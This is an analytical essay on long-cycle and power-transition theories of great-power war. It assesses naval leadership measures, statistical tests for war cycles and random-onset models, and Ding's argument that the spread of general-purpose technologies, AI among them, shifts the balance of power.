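The theorists call a state the world power when it holds about half or more of the global powers' total naval strength. They change how they measure that strength as warships change. Until 1654 they count state-owned, ocean-going armed sailing ships. From 1655 they count ships of the line, the large warships that fought in line of battle, and the minimum number of guns for inclusion rises from thirty to sixty. After 1815 they add naval spending, and from 1861 they count first-class battleships. After 1945 they count heavy aircraft carriers and, later, nuclear attack submarines and missile warheads at sea.

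By this measure, some leaders were much stronger than others. In Thompson's early figures in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Portugal held more than half of the total in every year from 1502 to 1544, and Britain did so in all but one year from 1809 to 1834. The Dutch were below half in most years after 1619. In its first period as leader, Britain exceeded half only in 1719–23 and averaged 47 percent from 1714 to 1750. The English navy overtook the Dutch navy in 1676, twelve years before the start of the war in which Rasler and Thompson place the change of leader.

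Thompson thought most earlier evidence on long waves did not measure what the theories were about, so he calculated growth rates for leading sectors from 1760 to 1985 to test the economic half of the theory. Once he allowed for the rise and decline of the leading economy, the series closely matched the wave dates of Schumpeter, Kuznets and the Dutch economist J. J. van Duijn.

Rasler and Thompson then applied Granger tests, which Goldstein had also used, to nineteenth- and twentieth-century data on Britain and the United States. Rapid growth in leading sectors led to a dominant share of world output in those sectors and to a naval lead that lasted somewhat longer. War also affected innovation and both kinds of leadership. Rafael Reuveny and Thompson later reached much the same result with a model that handled several variables at once. They also found, as Thompson reports, that the leader's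 new industries raised world growth, while world growth slowed the leader's industries. We would expect this if the lead erodes as technology spreads.

These tests are good evidence that new industries change relative power, at least for Britain and the United States. They provide much less evidence on whether such changes cause global wars. Their war variable measures British and American fighting and military preparation, which Rasler and Thompson acknowledge in a note is not the same as global war. The tests also cover only one complete global war, that of 1914–45.

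### Disputed wars and a doubtful leader

The Thirty Years' War, which the theorists leave out, also comes at the wrong time for their theory. It began in 1618, nine years into the phase of Dutch world power, when there should have been relatively little conflict. The Dutch themselves went back to war with Spain in 1621. The theorists' definition excludes the Thirty Years' War because the Dutch already led. To answer the charge that this definition assumes part of the theory, Thompson and Rasler (1988) examined how each of a set of candidate wars affected the concentration of power over nearly five centuries in *War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration*. This method is fairer, but the theory's long-run measure of power is naval, and a war fought mainly in Germany was unlikely to have much effect on it.

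The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 looks more like a global war, since Britain and France fought in Europe, North America and India. By Levy's count, this war and the War of the Austrian Succession together killed about 1.4 million people, and each involved every great power. The theorists expect agenda-setting to be the second most violent phase of a cycle. They add that French sea power had been in relative decline since a defeat in 1692, so France could not turn the fighting into a contest for supremacy. The naval figures partly support them, since Britain did not regain half of the naval total until 1809. Still, Britain led before and after the Seven Years' War, as it did before and after the Napoleonic Wars. On the theorists' criteria, the main difference between the two cases is how far ahead Britain was afterwards.

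Counting the two world wars as one also protects the theory. On its own, the First World War produced no leader and so would not qualify as a global war, although it killed more soldiers than any earlier war between the great powers. The theorists could say that the Second World War completed the defeat of the same challenger, but Levy points out that the Thirty Years' War also completed the defeat of Spain.

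Portugal is the most doubtful of the leaders. Wallerstein saw Spain as the dominant state of the sixteenth century, but Modelski replied that Spain "operated on the fringes" and that Portugal had seized the heart of the existing trading system. Thompson requires only that Portugal led in trade between regions, and does not claim that it led as the United States did after 1945. He describes its system in the western Indian Ocean as essentially a protection racket, in which merchants paid for permission to trade. It is also unclear whether the fighting of 1494–1516 was one war. France was the challenger in Italy, but Portugal was fighting for the spice trade thousands of miles away. The best link between the two conflicts is that both weakened Venice, which had controlled the western end of that trade.

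### Tight and loose links between the economy and war

The political scientist Richard Rosecrance (1987) discussed Modelski's and Gilpin's books and Goldstein's early work on waves in *Long cycle theory and international relations*, a review written while the theory was still developing. He contrasted cyclical change with secular change, which moves in one direction, and drew attention to trade barriers. Tariffs were high in 1870–1914, the period for which Choucri and North had connected growth with conflict, and he thought even a very good recent book on empires had overlooked the relationship between rising tariffs and imperialism. If tariffs helped turn industrial competition into a scramble for territory, similar competition under open trade might be less dangerous. Rasler and Thompson, however, see protectionism as largely a product of the leader's decline, so on their view we should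 expect it to return in every cycle.

Thompson, who cites the review, responded to such criticism by offering his series on leading sectors as firmer evidence that long waves exist. Rasler and Thompson list Rosecrance among the critics whose objections they have considered, and they say that nobody in the debate claims that wars occur at strictly regular intervals. They also deny that their theory is deterministic, arguing that global wars emerged at a particular time and can disappear.

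Rasler and Thompson divide theories that connect growth and war into "tight" and "loose" coevolution. In their own tight version, the rise of new industries leads directly to a struggle over leadership, and its outcome makes the next surge possible. In the loose version, which they attribute to Goldstein and the political scientist Brian Pollins, the economy and war have separate rhythms that affect each other, as in the war-chest argument. Pollins also argues that states have sometimes channelled the tensions of growth into colonial expansion instead of war.

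These versions differ on which kind of growth is dangerous. Growth shared equally by all the great powers could make wars larger under the loose version, but under the tight version it would not start a struggle over leadership, because no state would gain or lose a lead. The statistical tests do not settle which version is right, because a state with growing new industries will have more money for its navy under either one.

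The theorists have changed their account of how leadership cycles relate to long waves. In 1981 Modelski matched each leadership cycle to two long waves. By 1984 he and Thompson were treating the two processes as separate, and Thompson had found that changes in naval concentration did not correlate with the long wave. Their 1996 book again argued for a tight link, but it now dated the waves by the output of leading sectors. Modelski had placed global wars in upswings, whereas the later scheme places them in "start-up" phases, which other writers usually call downswings. The production dates in the previous section also put most of the industrial-age wars in downswings. But since the theorists have fitted the theory to the same wars under opposite datings, the wars' position in the wave is weak evidence for it.

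### Energy and the next leader

In 2012 Thompson gave energy a larger part in the theory. Britain's first industrial innovations still ran largely on horses, charcoal and water, and the larger gains came when the country turned to coal. He therefore hypothesizes that the growth surge after a global war has a greater effect than the one before it. He also thinks that energy use can show more clearly than shares of trade or production when a leader has passed its peak. British energy use per person rose almost sixfold between 1800 and 1900, then levelled off from about 1910 until after the Second World War. American use per person rose by 47 percent between 1950 and 1975, peaked in about 1980 and stayed roughly flat until 2005.

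Thompson's later revision, *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, distinguishes leads in commerce, technology and energy. Only the Netherlands, industrial Britain and the United States had all three. Portugal and Britain in its first period of leadership led only in commerce, and Portugal's lead covered only a limited area. This brings Thompson close to Wallerstein, who recognises the same three leaders, and reduces the theory's five cases to three strong ones.

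The revision also leads Thompson to consider another change of leader less likely this century. He thinks a strong new leader would need a cheap new source of energy, and that few people expect the world to give up fossil fuels much before the end of the century. He also suggests that no single economy may dominate innovation again. New technologies would then appear in several places at different times, and the waves might flatten out.

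### The window from 2030 to 2050

Theorists date the next global-war phase by extending the earlier phases forward, and they do not agree exactly on the dates. Modelski's 1995 dating puts its start in 2026, which would mean it has just begun. His later paper, *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System*, starts the next wave in 2030 but calls that date "obviously arbitrary".

Modelski also thought the next leader could be decided without a war. He expected a formal organisation of democratic states to gradually take over the leader's role, and in the later paper he warned that the past connection with global war "is not a sound prescription for the future". Rasler and Thompson were less confident of a peaceful outcome. They agreed that nuclear weapons make a global war irrational, but pointed out that challengers had repeatedly made the irrational choice to fight on several fronts.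 Governments also do not always know that a limited war will become a general one.

They thought that East Asia might replace Europe as the region where a land power's ambitions clash with the leading sea power. In their view, China could follow the path of Habsburg Spain, France or Germany, but it could also break up or join a liberal trading order. Writing in the late 1990s, they saw American and Japanese firms well ahead in information systems and did not expect China to be the main competitor in technology. The theory's indicator is the country where the first surge in each pair begins. By that measure, the information industries suggest a second period of American leadership, like Britain's second, with China as the challenger.

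In *The Ceaseless Wheel of World War*, a master's thesis from Vienna, Southworth (2025) advises against using the theory for prediction, arguing that this goes against Modelski's intent. That is hard to reconcile with the future dates Modelski published, though he did hedge them. Southworth also examined whether global wars recur because leaders have no formative experience of the last one. Among 92 monarchs, ministers and other decision-makers, inexperience of war was loosely associated with the decision to enter one, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

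AI's place in the timetable is unsettled. A 1991 scheme that Thompson reproduces lists AI among the technologies emerging between 1980 and 2060. If AI belongs with the information industries, its growth is part of the surge that ends in about 2030, and a struggle over leadership should follow. If it is the start of a new cluster, its period of high growth is not due until 2050, after that struggle.

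## Whether the cycles survive statistical tests

Goldstein's warning about the 2020s and Modelski's dates for the next global war both come from counting forward from past wars. Such forecasts are useful only if the gaps between those wars follow a pattern. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because they define "cycle" differently.

### Two meanings of "cycle"

In the strict sense, a cycle has a fixed period. If the period is fifty years, the level of war in any year tends to resemble the level fifty years earlier and fifty years later. In the looser sense, a cycle is a series of phases that always come in the same order but vary in length. Goldstein, in *Defining Long Cycles*, prefers the looser sense because people make choices, and he does not expect their affairs to follow a fixed schedule. He borrows Wallerstein's comparison with breathing, in which breaths vary in length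 but physiologists do not argue about whether animals breathe.

The strict claim is easy to refute because it gives a date for the next peak, but the loose claim is much harder to refute. Any series that goes up and down alternates between stretches above and below its average, so an analyst who can put the boundaries anywhere will always find two repeating phases. Goldstein dated his war cycles from the peaks in war deaths, and the eight complete ones lasted between 28 and 65 years. After the peak that ended in 1918, that range would have allowed the next one to end at any time from 1946 to 1983, which still just misses the end of the Second World War in 1945.

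Goldstein accepts part of this criticism. He writes that in a single series, only a fixed period can distinguish a cycle from superficial ups and downs. But he thinks that when prices, production and war rise and fall together across many countries, something systematic must be driving them. The economist Silverberg replies in *When is a Wave a Wave?* (2005) that two series can be correlated without either containing a wave. He adds that without a rule for converting calendar time into cycle time, almost any random process would count as cyclical.

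Goldstein also argues that world history is a single case, not a sample, so the usual tests against chance do not really apply to it. If so, the theory's results on such tests are not evidence for or against it.

### Looking for a period in five centuries of war

Levy, whose list of great-power wars most of these researchers use, saw "no hints of any cyclical pattern" in it. As Goldstein points out, Levy inspected the figures without running a test, partly because J. David Singer and Melvin Small had already looked for cycles statistically and found none. Goldstein thought Singer and Small's data, which began after 1815, covered too short a time. When he ran his own correlation test on the years since 1815, he found only a weak peak at 26 years, which came entirely from the two world wars. The borderline peak at fifty to sixty years appeared only with the full record from 1495.

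Goldstein found no similar peak in any economic series he tried, including his best price series. If there is a fifty-year rhythm, it is more regular in war than in the economy. This is a problem for a theory in which economic growth sets the timing of large wars. Goldstein suggests that something social, such as the passing of a generation, may keep the rhythm regular.

Other researchers used spectral analysis, which treats a series as the sum of regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each length accounts for. A fifty-year cycle would produce a peak at fifty years. Conybeare (1990), in *A random walk down the road to war*, applied the method to 481 years of data on war and prices and found no cycle in either. He concluded that war follows a random walk, in which each year's level is the previous year's level plus a random change. A random walk can drift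 up or down for decades, so its graph often seems to contain waves. Conybeare also found only weak evidence that war and prices cause one another, whereas Goldstein had found that war predicted prices from 1790 onwards.

Nathaniel Beck reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations* (1991). Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares (2011), in *Cycles in Politics*, report that he found no strong periodic component in Goldstein's war series, although war and inflation did tend to move together, especially after 1815. Beck held that only "fixed period models are meaningful models of cyclic phenomena". He also warned that spectral analysis requires a series whose average and variance stay constant, and this one changed sharply around 1815, when its average fell by about two-thirds and its variance rose by more than three-quarters.

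Goldstein reasonably replied that spectral analysis would miss cycles of varying length. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues show this with an artificial series in which a three-year cycle becomes a five-year cycle for two decades and then changes back. The method misses the five-year cycle completely. They therefore used wavelets, short waves that a researcher slides along the record to see which cycle lengths are strong at which dates. In the war data they found a cycle of about sixty years from the early 1700s to the mid-1800s, and one of about thirty years in the twentieth century.

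This is the best statistical evidence for a war cycle, but it is modest. A sixty-year cycle can repeat only two or three times between the early 1700s and the mid-1800s, and the thirty-year cycle is essentially the gap between the world wars. The sixty-year cycle is also significant only at the 10 percent level, and a wavelet test covers so many combinations of date and length that some should reach that level by chance. The same researchers found little support for Goldstein's claim that cycles in war come before cycles in inflation.

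### Why long records seem to contain long waves

Silverberg tested Modelski and Thompson's sea-power data as well as the war deaths. He first had to recalculate naval concentration. Modelski and Thompson had chosen a leader for each period between global wars and tracked its share, even in years when another navy was larger, so their index partly depended on their dates for the cycle. Silverberg instead used the Herfindahl index, the sum of every state's squared share of the total. It equals 1 if one state has all the ships and 0.1 if ten states have equal fleets.

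He found no spike at 110 years, roughly the length Modelski and Thompson claim for a leadership cycle. Longer waves were simply stronger, and a wave twice as long was about three and a half times as strong. War deaths showed a similar pattern for lengths between eight and a hundred years, once he allowed for their tendency to cluster.

A series like this appears to have a natural period even though it has none. Silverberg points out that the largest visible wave will always be about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of statistics and found cycles of fifty to sixty years, so this explains the Kondratieff wave well. It explains the leadership cycle less well, because five centuries of data should then have produced a wave of about 250 years.

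Silverberg describes the sea-power and war series as having long memory, which means that high years tend to follow high years for longer than we would expect by chance, as they do with floods on the Nile. Long memory cannot be used to predict when a run of high years will end. Silverberg's measure of memory is zero if shocks fade quickly and one for a random walk. He obtained 0.89 for sea power and 0.34 for war, so war is less persistent on his estimate than on Conybeare's.

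Goldstein had found only weak waves in output, using ten production series compared with 28 for prices. Silverberg found no distinct period in output. He and D. Lehnert also built a model economy in which innovations arrived at random and drove growth. When they dated the long waves in the model's output, innovation seemed to rise and fall with them, although they had built no waves into the model. Economists who find inventions bunching in one phase of a Kondratieff wave may be seeing the same illusion.

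In *War Cycles*, Tausch (2007) answered Beck and Silverberg by suggesting that scholars speak of "tendencies" or "waves" instead of cycles. He then fitted a sixth-order polynomial, a curve that can change direction up to five times, to great-power war deaths in each of three periods. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation in 1495–1648, 34 percent in 1649–1816 and 50 percent in 1817–1945. These fits do not answer the criticism, because Tausch ended each period with one of the largest wars on record, so every curve was bound to finish high, and he did not compare the fits with what random data would give.

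Tausch also collected other scholars' forecasts. Terry Boswell expected a global war between 2010 and 2020, which did not happen. Christopher Chase-Dunn and Bruce Podobnik put the chance of one by about 2020 at fifty-fifty, a forecast that the absence of war cannot refute. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, a 2025 article, compares measures of American and British decline and supports Modelski's account of the leadership cycle, but two leaders are too few to show that a sequence recurs at regular intervals.

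### Wars that begin at random

The main rival to all these theories comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war statistics in the mid-twentieth century. He proposed that wars begin at random, with the same chance of a new war every year, however long the world has been at peace. He also proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power.

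In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) restates his 2018 study, which tested both ideas on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with random timing. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, which means that wars at least ten times as deadly are only three or four times as rare.

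This makes the record of wars very hard to interpret. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might well conclude that heights were falling. Long periods with only small wars can likewise mislead us into thinking that wars are getting smaller.

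Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. There were ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 but only five between 1940 and 2003. To see whether chance could produce this contrast, he kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. Of the simulated histories, 62 percent had a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003, and about 11 percent had one as violent as 1914–39.

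Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, explain why wars vary so much in size. They compared each year's battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 with the previous year's. Often there was no change, partly because the data spread some totals evenly over several years. Otherwise, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. A few wars escalate repeatedly and become enormous, while most stay small. Models without escalation failed to produce wars as large as the real ones. Only 18 of the wars between states lasted more than a year, so they relied heavily on civil wars. If they are right, the size of a war depends largely on what happens after it starts. Goldstein could reply that full treasuries make escalation more likely, which the model does not test because it does not include state finances.

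Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that the pattern stayed so stable while technology, population and the number of states changed so much. This is some evidence against a large and lasting effect of technology on war in general. It is much weaker evidence about great-power wars, which make up only about a tenth of wars between states. Their rate could double for thirty years without changing the overall pattern much.

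### Whether the peace since 1945 is a trend

If wars begin at random, the long peace among the great powers may be luck. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward (2002) report Levy's estimate that, if wars had continued at the rate of the previous five centuries, the chance of no war between the leading states from 1945 to 1989 was about 0.005. They think this exaggerates how unusual the peace was. Between 1816 and 2000, pairs of great powers spent a combined 2,660 years at peace with each other, and about a third of those years (881) marked the start of an unbroken 42-year run of peace.

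This comparison is too generous, because two states can stay at peace much more easily than all the great powers can at once. Siverson and Ward's other point is stronger. Fewer pairs of great powers could fight in 1947–2000, when there were on average 11.8 pairs, than in 1871–1913, when there were 19.9.

By one count, there have been ten great-power wars since 1816, including Korea, or roughly one every two decades. At that rate, any given gap between wars has about a 12 percent chance of lasting at least 42 years and about a 3 percent chance of lasting at least 73 years, the time since the Korean armistice of 1953. But people notice the current gap because it is the longest, and the chance that at least one of ten gaps would last that long is about 23 percent. The long peace since 1953 is some evidence that the rate of war has changed, but a constant rate could also have produced it.

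Clauset estimates that the post-1945 pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He concludes that the overall rate or size of wars may have changed, but not dramatically. He also notes that peace in Europe coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the two may have cancelled out in his worldwide figures.

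Other statisticians have looked for dates when the record changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars but modelled the sizes of all of them, not just the largest. They found that a change for the better most likely came in 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, included civil wars and allowed for any number of changes. They found changes in the nineteenth century, on either side of the world wars, and near the end of the Cold War. In a 2019 preprint, they dated these to the 1830s, about 1910, about 1950, and 1994.

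Researchers disagree partly over whether to count deaths or deaths per head of world population. Clauset objects that dividing by a fast-growing population will almost always produce a decline. But Fagan and colleagues found their main changes with both measures, so this objection does not refute their result. The findings are compatible if wars became moderately smaller after 1950. A search for the best dividing date could detect a change of that size even if it was too small for Clauset to rule out chance. Such a change would also make the rate and size of wars before 1950 a poor guide to the risk today.

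### How easily transitions and wars coincide

The random-onset model also shows how often great wars would coincide with technology transitions by chance. Suppose five transitions, each lasting 30 years, occurred between 1780 and 2020 without overlapping. They would cover 150 of the 240 years, so a war with a random start date would have a 62.5 percent chance of beginning during a transition. For three independent wars, the chance that all three would do so is about 24 percent (0.625³), and the chance that at least two would is about 68 percent.

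The result depends on how we date the transitions. If each lasted 40 years, they would cover five-sixths of the period, and all three wars would fall inside them by chance 58 percent of the time. With only three transitions of 30 years, the figure is about 5 percent. An author who chooses the dates after looking at the wars can therefore make the coincidence look either trivial or striking. The wars are also not independent. If we count the two world wars as one, both remaining cases would fall inside five 30-year transitions 39 percent of the time.

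If transitions doubled the yearly risk of a great war, the chance that all three wars would fall inside the five transitions would rise from 24 to 46 percent. Even a perfect match would therefore favour the theory by less than two to one. Two wars out of three would be about as likely with the doubled risk (41 percent) as without it (44 percent), so that result would be almost no evidence either way. The probability of a chance match would fall below 5 percent only with at least seven independent wars, all inside transitions.

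If every transition brought a hegemonic war, computing should have brought one by now, so even these few cases can refute that claim. But they are too few to show whether transitions raise the risk by half, double it or leave it unchanged. The separate links in the argument are easier to test, because states' shares of world industry and military power change every year and there are many pairs of rivals to compare, including those that did not go to war.

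## How general-purpose technologies change the balance of power

Scholars disagree about how new technology changes the relative power of states. Under the two main accounts, power shifts at different times, which matters for war. If a state gains by creating a new industry and keeping rivals out of it, its power should jump soon after the breakthrough and shrink as others copy it. If it gains by using a new technology throughout its economy, its power should grow slowly, and the change should come decades later.

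Modelski and Thompson based their leadership cycles on the older, leading-sector account. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, who wrote that great powers had become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this view, a government should fund frontier research, train the best scientists and keep its discoveries from leaking abroad.

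Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed the diffusion account in his 2021 thesis and developed it in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a general-purpose technology does little for an economy when it first appears. Firms in many industries have to redesign their products and workplaces around it, and they need people who can adapt it to a particular business, such as a brewery or a shipyard. A country therefore gains most by training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding calls the courses and institutions that do this "skill infrastructure". Once the technology has reached enough industries, productivity rises across the economy, and the country pulls ahead of its rivals, possibly including the one that invented the technology.

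### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two accounts against each other in three periods.

| Period | Leading sectors and the country ahead in them | Technology that spread widely, according to Ding | Country that came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | cotton and iron; Britain | machinery and the factory system | Britain |
| Second Industrial Revolution, to 1914 | chemicals; Germany | machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
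| Late twentieth century | consumer electronics and semiconductors; Japan | computers | United States |

British cotton output soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but cotton textiles produced only a small part of the later rise in productivity and income per head (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book). Ding attributes Britain's lead to the use of machinery in many trades at once. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes taught working people at night. Steam, the usual textbook example of a general-purpose technology, is not central to this explanation.

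In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists and dominated the new chemical industry, yet the United States took the lead in productivity. Ding attributes this lead to machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts for products as different as guns, sewing machines and bicycles. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. Electricity came too late to explain much of this, since electric motors were still rare in American factories in 1899. If we date the transition by electricity, we miss the technology that, according to Ding, changed the balance of power before 1914.

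Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and according to the leading-sector account, Japan should then have overtaken the United States. Instead, its economy stagnated in the 1990s, while American productivity surged. Ding argues that American universities had trained many more people in software skills, so computers spread further through the American economy, especially in services. The gains were slow to arrive even in the United States, where the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

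These cases distinguish between the two accounts less clearly than they appear to in the table. Under both, Britain should lead in the first period. In the second, Modelski and Thompson credit the United States with the new steel, chemical and electrical industries, so American success counts against the leading-sector account only if chemicals were the sector that mattered most. Japan is therefore the one case where the accounts clearly disagree, but the collapse of Japanese share and land prices at the start of the 1990s may explain much of the country's stagnation.

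### Whether Japan was ever a challenger

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of four reviews with a reply from Ding, the reviewer David Kang raises a more basic doubt about the Japanese case. He argues that Japan had too few people ever to catch up with the United States. By his figures it had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times America's output per head. He also blames successive governments for avoiding economic reform. Japan grew by about 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, and Kang calculates that growth of 3 percent would have left it with an economy almost as large as China's.

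Ding replies that Japan had about half as many people as the United States. He adds that population is a poor guide to power anyway, because a populous state has to spend much of its income on welfare and security at home. He prefers a measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley, which combines total output with output per head. In the early 1990s, Ding says, Japan's output per head reached about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent.

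These two figures are inconsistent, because a country with half the people and 85 percent of the output per head would produce about 43 percent as much in total. The higher figure for total output probably uses market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong, while the figure for output per head seems to adjust for price differences. If we adjust both, Japan's total output never came close to America's. The same problem affects Ding's claim that China, at about 65 percent of American output, has further to go than Japan did, because China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for prices. Kang's objection therefore still has force, and the Japanese case is weaker evidence for diffusion than it appears.

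### Skills and the spread of computers

Ding also tested part of the theory statistically on a broad sample of countries. He found that countries whose institutions trained software engineers better tended to use computers more widely. The reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that this complements the historical cases by showing that the argument applies to more than a few leading states.

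However, the test covers only the step from skills to diffusion, not the later steps from diffusion to productivity and from productivity to power. A correlation between skills and diffusion also does not show which came first, since a country that already uses many computers will want more people who can program them.

Newer data allow a similar comparison for AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in projects on the software-sharing site GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 percent of the American code in the sample, compared with 12 to 24 percent in Germany, France, India, Russia and China. China had the lowest share, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, which announced the study's publication in *Science*. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced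 ones became more productive. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills, since access to AI alone did not produce the gains. The international comparison is less reliable, because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites instead of GitHub. The figures are also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### What the theory leaves out

In his case studies, Ding mostly assumes that technology changed the balance of power and examines how. He said in a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power, but asking a narrower question that begins "if technology played the driving role in Britain's rise". Rasler and Thompson provide more direct evidence for premise 1 by testing whether growth in new industries in Britain and the United States came before a larger share of world output and sea power.

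The theory also covers only economic power. Ding uses "power transition" to mean that one great power has overtaken another in productivity while remaining large enough to matter. He does not try to explain when states turn wealth into armies, how they choose allies or why they go to war. For example, in his account of the period before 1914, the United States gained most from the new technology, yet it never fought Britain over its rise. Britain instead fought Germany, which had led in chemicals but not in productivity.

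Several more steps separate productivity from military strength. A government has to tax the new wealth, spend it on its forces and reorganise those forces to use new equipment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, argues that how armed forces adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. A technology can therefore spread widely through an economy while the army is slow to change, and an army can sometimes modernise faster than the economy behind it. Wei and Solingen observe that the countries best at spreading technology do not always become hegemons.

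### An "apolitical" theory

In his review, "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions", Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but objects that governments in the book face no real choices or trade-offs. New technology creates losers, who may try to block it. A theory of how technology spreads should therefore explain why some governments overcome this resistance and others give in.

Drezner also doubts that the theory is useful for prediction. Nobody can be sure which new technologies will prove to be general-purpose, so an analyst may recognise the decisive one only after it has spread. If the benefits take decades to appear, governments set a power transition in motion long before anyone sees it. A leading power that notices its decline late may find that "even the best grand strategy is for naught".

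Ding accepts that the politics deserve more study and suggests where to start. Spreading a technology benefits many firms and workers a little each, whereas support for a leading sector goes to a small group that can lobby for it. This may explain why governments favour leading sectors even when broad training would do more good. He also thinks decentralised education systems may respond faster when an economy needs new engineering skills.

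Ding concedes less on whether the theory can be used for prediction. The economist Sergio Petralia has measured how general a technology is by counting the fields in which patents use its vocabulary, which can be done before the technology has had its full effect. Governments can also use the theory to see what to avoid. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy but concentrates too much on preventing leaks to China, and that turning away Chinese students would reduce its supply of engineers. When it comes to whether politicians can plan decades ahead, he replies that his job was to find out how technology affects power and that acting on it is up to them.

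Another objection, from Wei and Solingen, is that Ding does not specify in advance what makes skill infrastructure good, so he risks calling it good wherever the technology spread. Ding concedes that he gives no precise recipe. He says that only the function of skill infrastructure has stayed the same, while its form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. The statistical test partly avoids this problem because it measures training separately from the spread of computers, but the problem remains for the historical cases.

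The historian Victor Seow asks who decides that a technology has spread. A system that looks coherent from a distance is often uneven in practice, and officials tend to overstate its success. A government that relies on a rival's official claims may therefore overestimate how fast the rival is gaining.

### When rivalry speeds up technology

Wei and Solingen also ask whether wars might come before the spread of technology. Drezner had raised a broader version of this point in *Technological change and international relations* (2019), arguing that technology shapes world politics and that world politics also affects how fast technology changes. Milner and Solstad test this most thoroughly in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), where they study why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

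They reason that established firms usually oppose a new technology and press the government to obstruct it. A government that feels safe can give in to these firms, but one that fears its neighbours has more reason to modernise despite their opposition. In their formal model, firms reward the government for blocking a technology and consumers reward it for supporting one. The government chooses a level of support, *s*. With probability *p*, it later has a dispute with another state, whose strength is drawn at random from the range −γ to γ. If the two states are close enough in strength, both escalate. Otherwise the weaker one backs down.

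The model measures international competition as *p*/γ. When γ is small, power is spread evenly and most possible opponents are close to the government in strength, so a little more technology is more likely to change the outcome of a dispute. Support for new technology therefore rises as competition increases.

To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They compared yearly growth in the technologies' use per person with how concentrated power was among states. They measured concentration with an index that runs from zero, when all states have equal shares of power, to one, when a single state has it all. A state's share of power is the average of its shares of world population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use.

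Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the index of power concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in the average growth of technology use from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. The effect was about a fifth larger when the researchers dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. We would expect this increase if security concerns drive adoption.

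Swedish railways show how fear of other powers can lead a state to invest in a new technology. For more than 25 years, parliament refused to pay for them, and opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War, which broke out in 1853, made the great powers seem more dangerous. Supporters of the railways began comparing them to fortifications, and the state soon agreed to build the main lines. By the early 1870s, it was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

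The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from more than 80,000 observations, because every country in a given year has the same concentration score. There are only 188 separate values, and the index moves slowly from year to year. The main regression allows for errors that are related within each country and technology, but not for errors that all countries share in the same year, so its estimates are probably less precise than reported. A second test on the 188 yearly averages gives a similar result, with concentration alone accounting for about 40 percent of the variation.

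Milner and Solstad also used Granger tests, with lags of up to four years. Concentration helped to predict later adoption, but adoption did not help to predict later concentration. This is weak evidence against premise 1, because four years is too short for a process that Ding thinks takes decades. The adoption series is also a worldwide total, so it would rise even if every great power adopted a technology at the same speed and the balance between them stayed the same. Milner and Solstad expect adoption and concentration to influence each other in the long run.

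The finding is a more serious problem for arguments based on technology transitions and wars happening at the same time. In the same study, periods when power was less concentrated also had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending. Evenly matched rivals may therefore both adopt technology faster and fight more often. In that case, wars and transitions would tend to occur together even if transitions did not cause wars.

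### How fast the balance shifts

Technologies commonly take decades to spread, as electricity did. At Milner and Solstad's average rate, the use of a technology per person doubles about every sixteen years, and even at the faster rate it doubles about every twelve. Economists such as Zvi Griliches have argued that a single industry can need a generation to make good use of a new technology.

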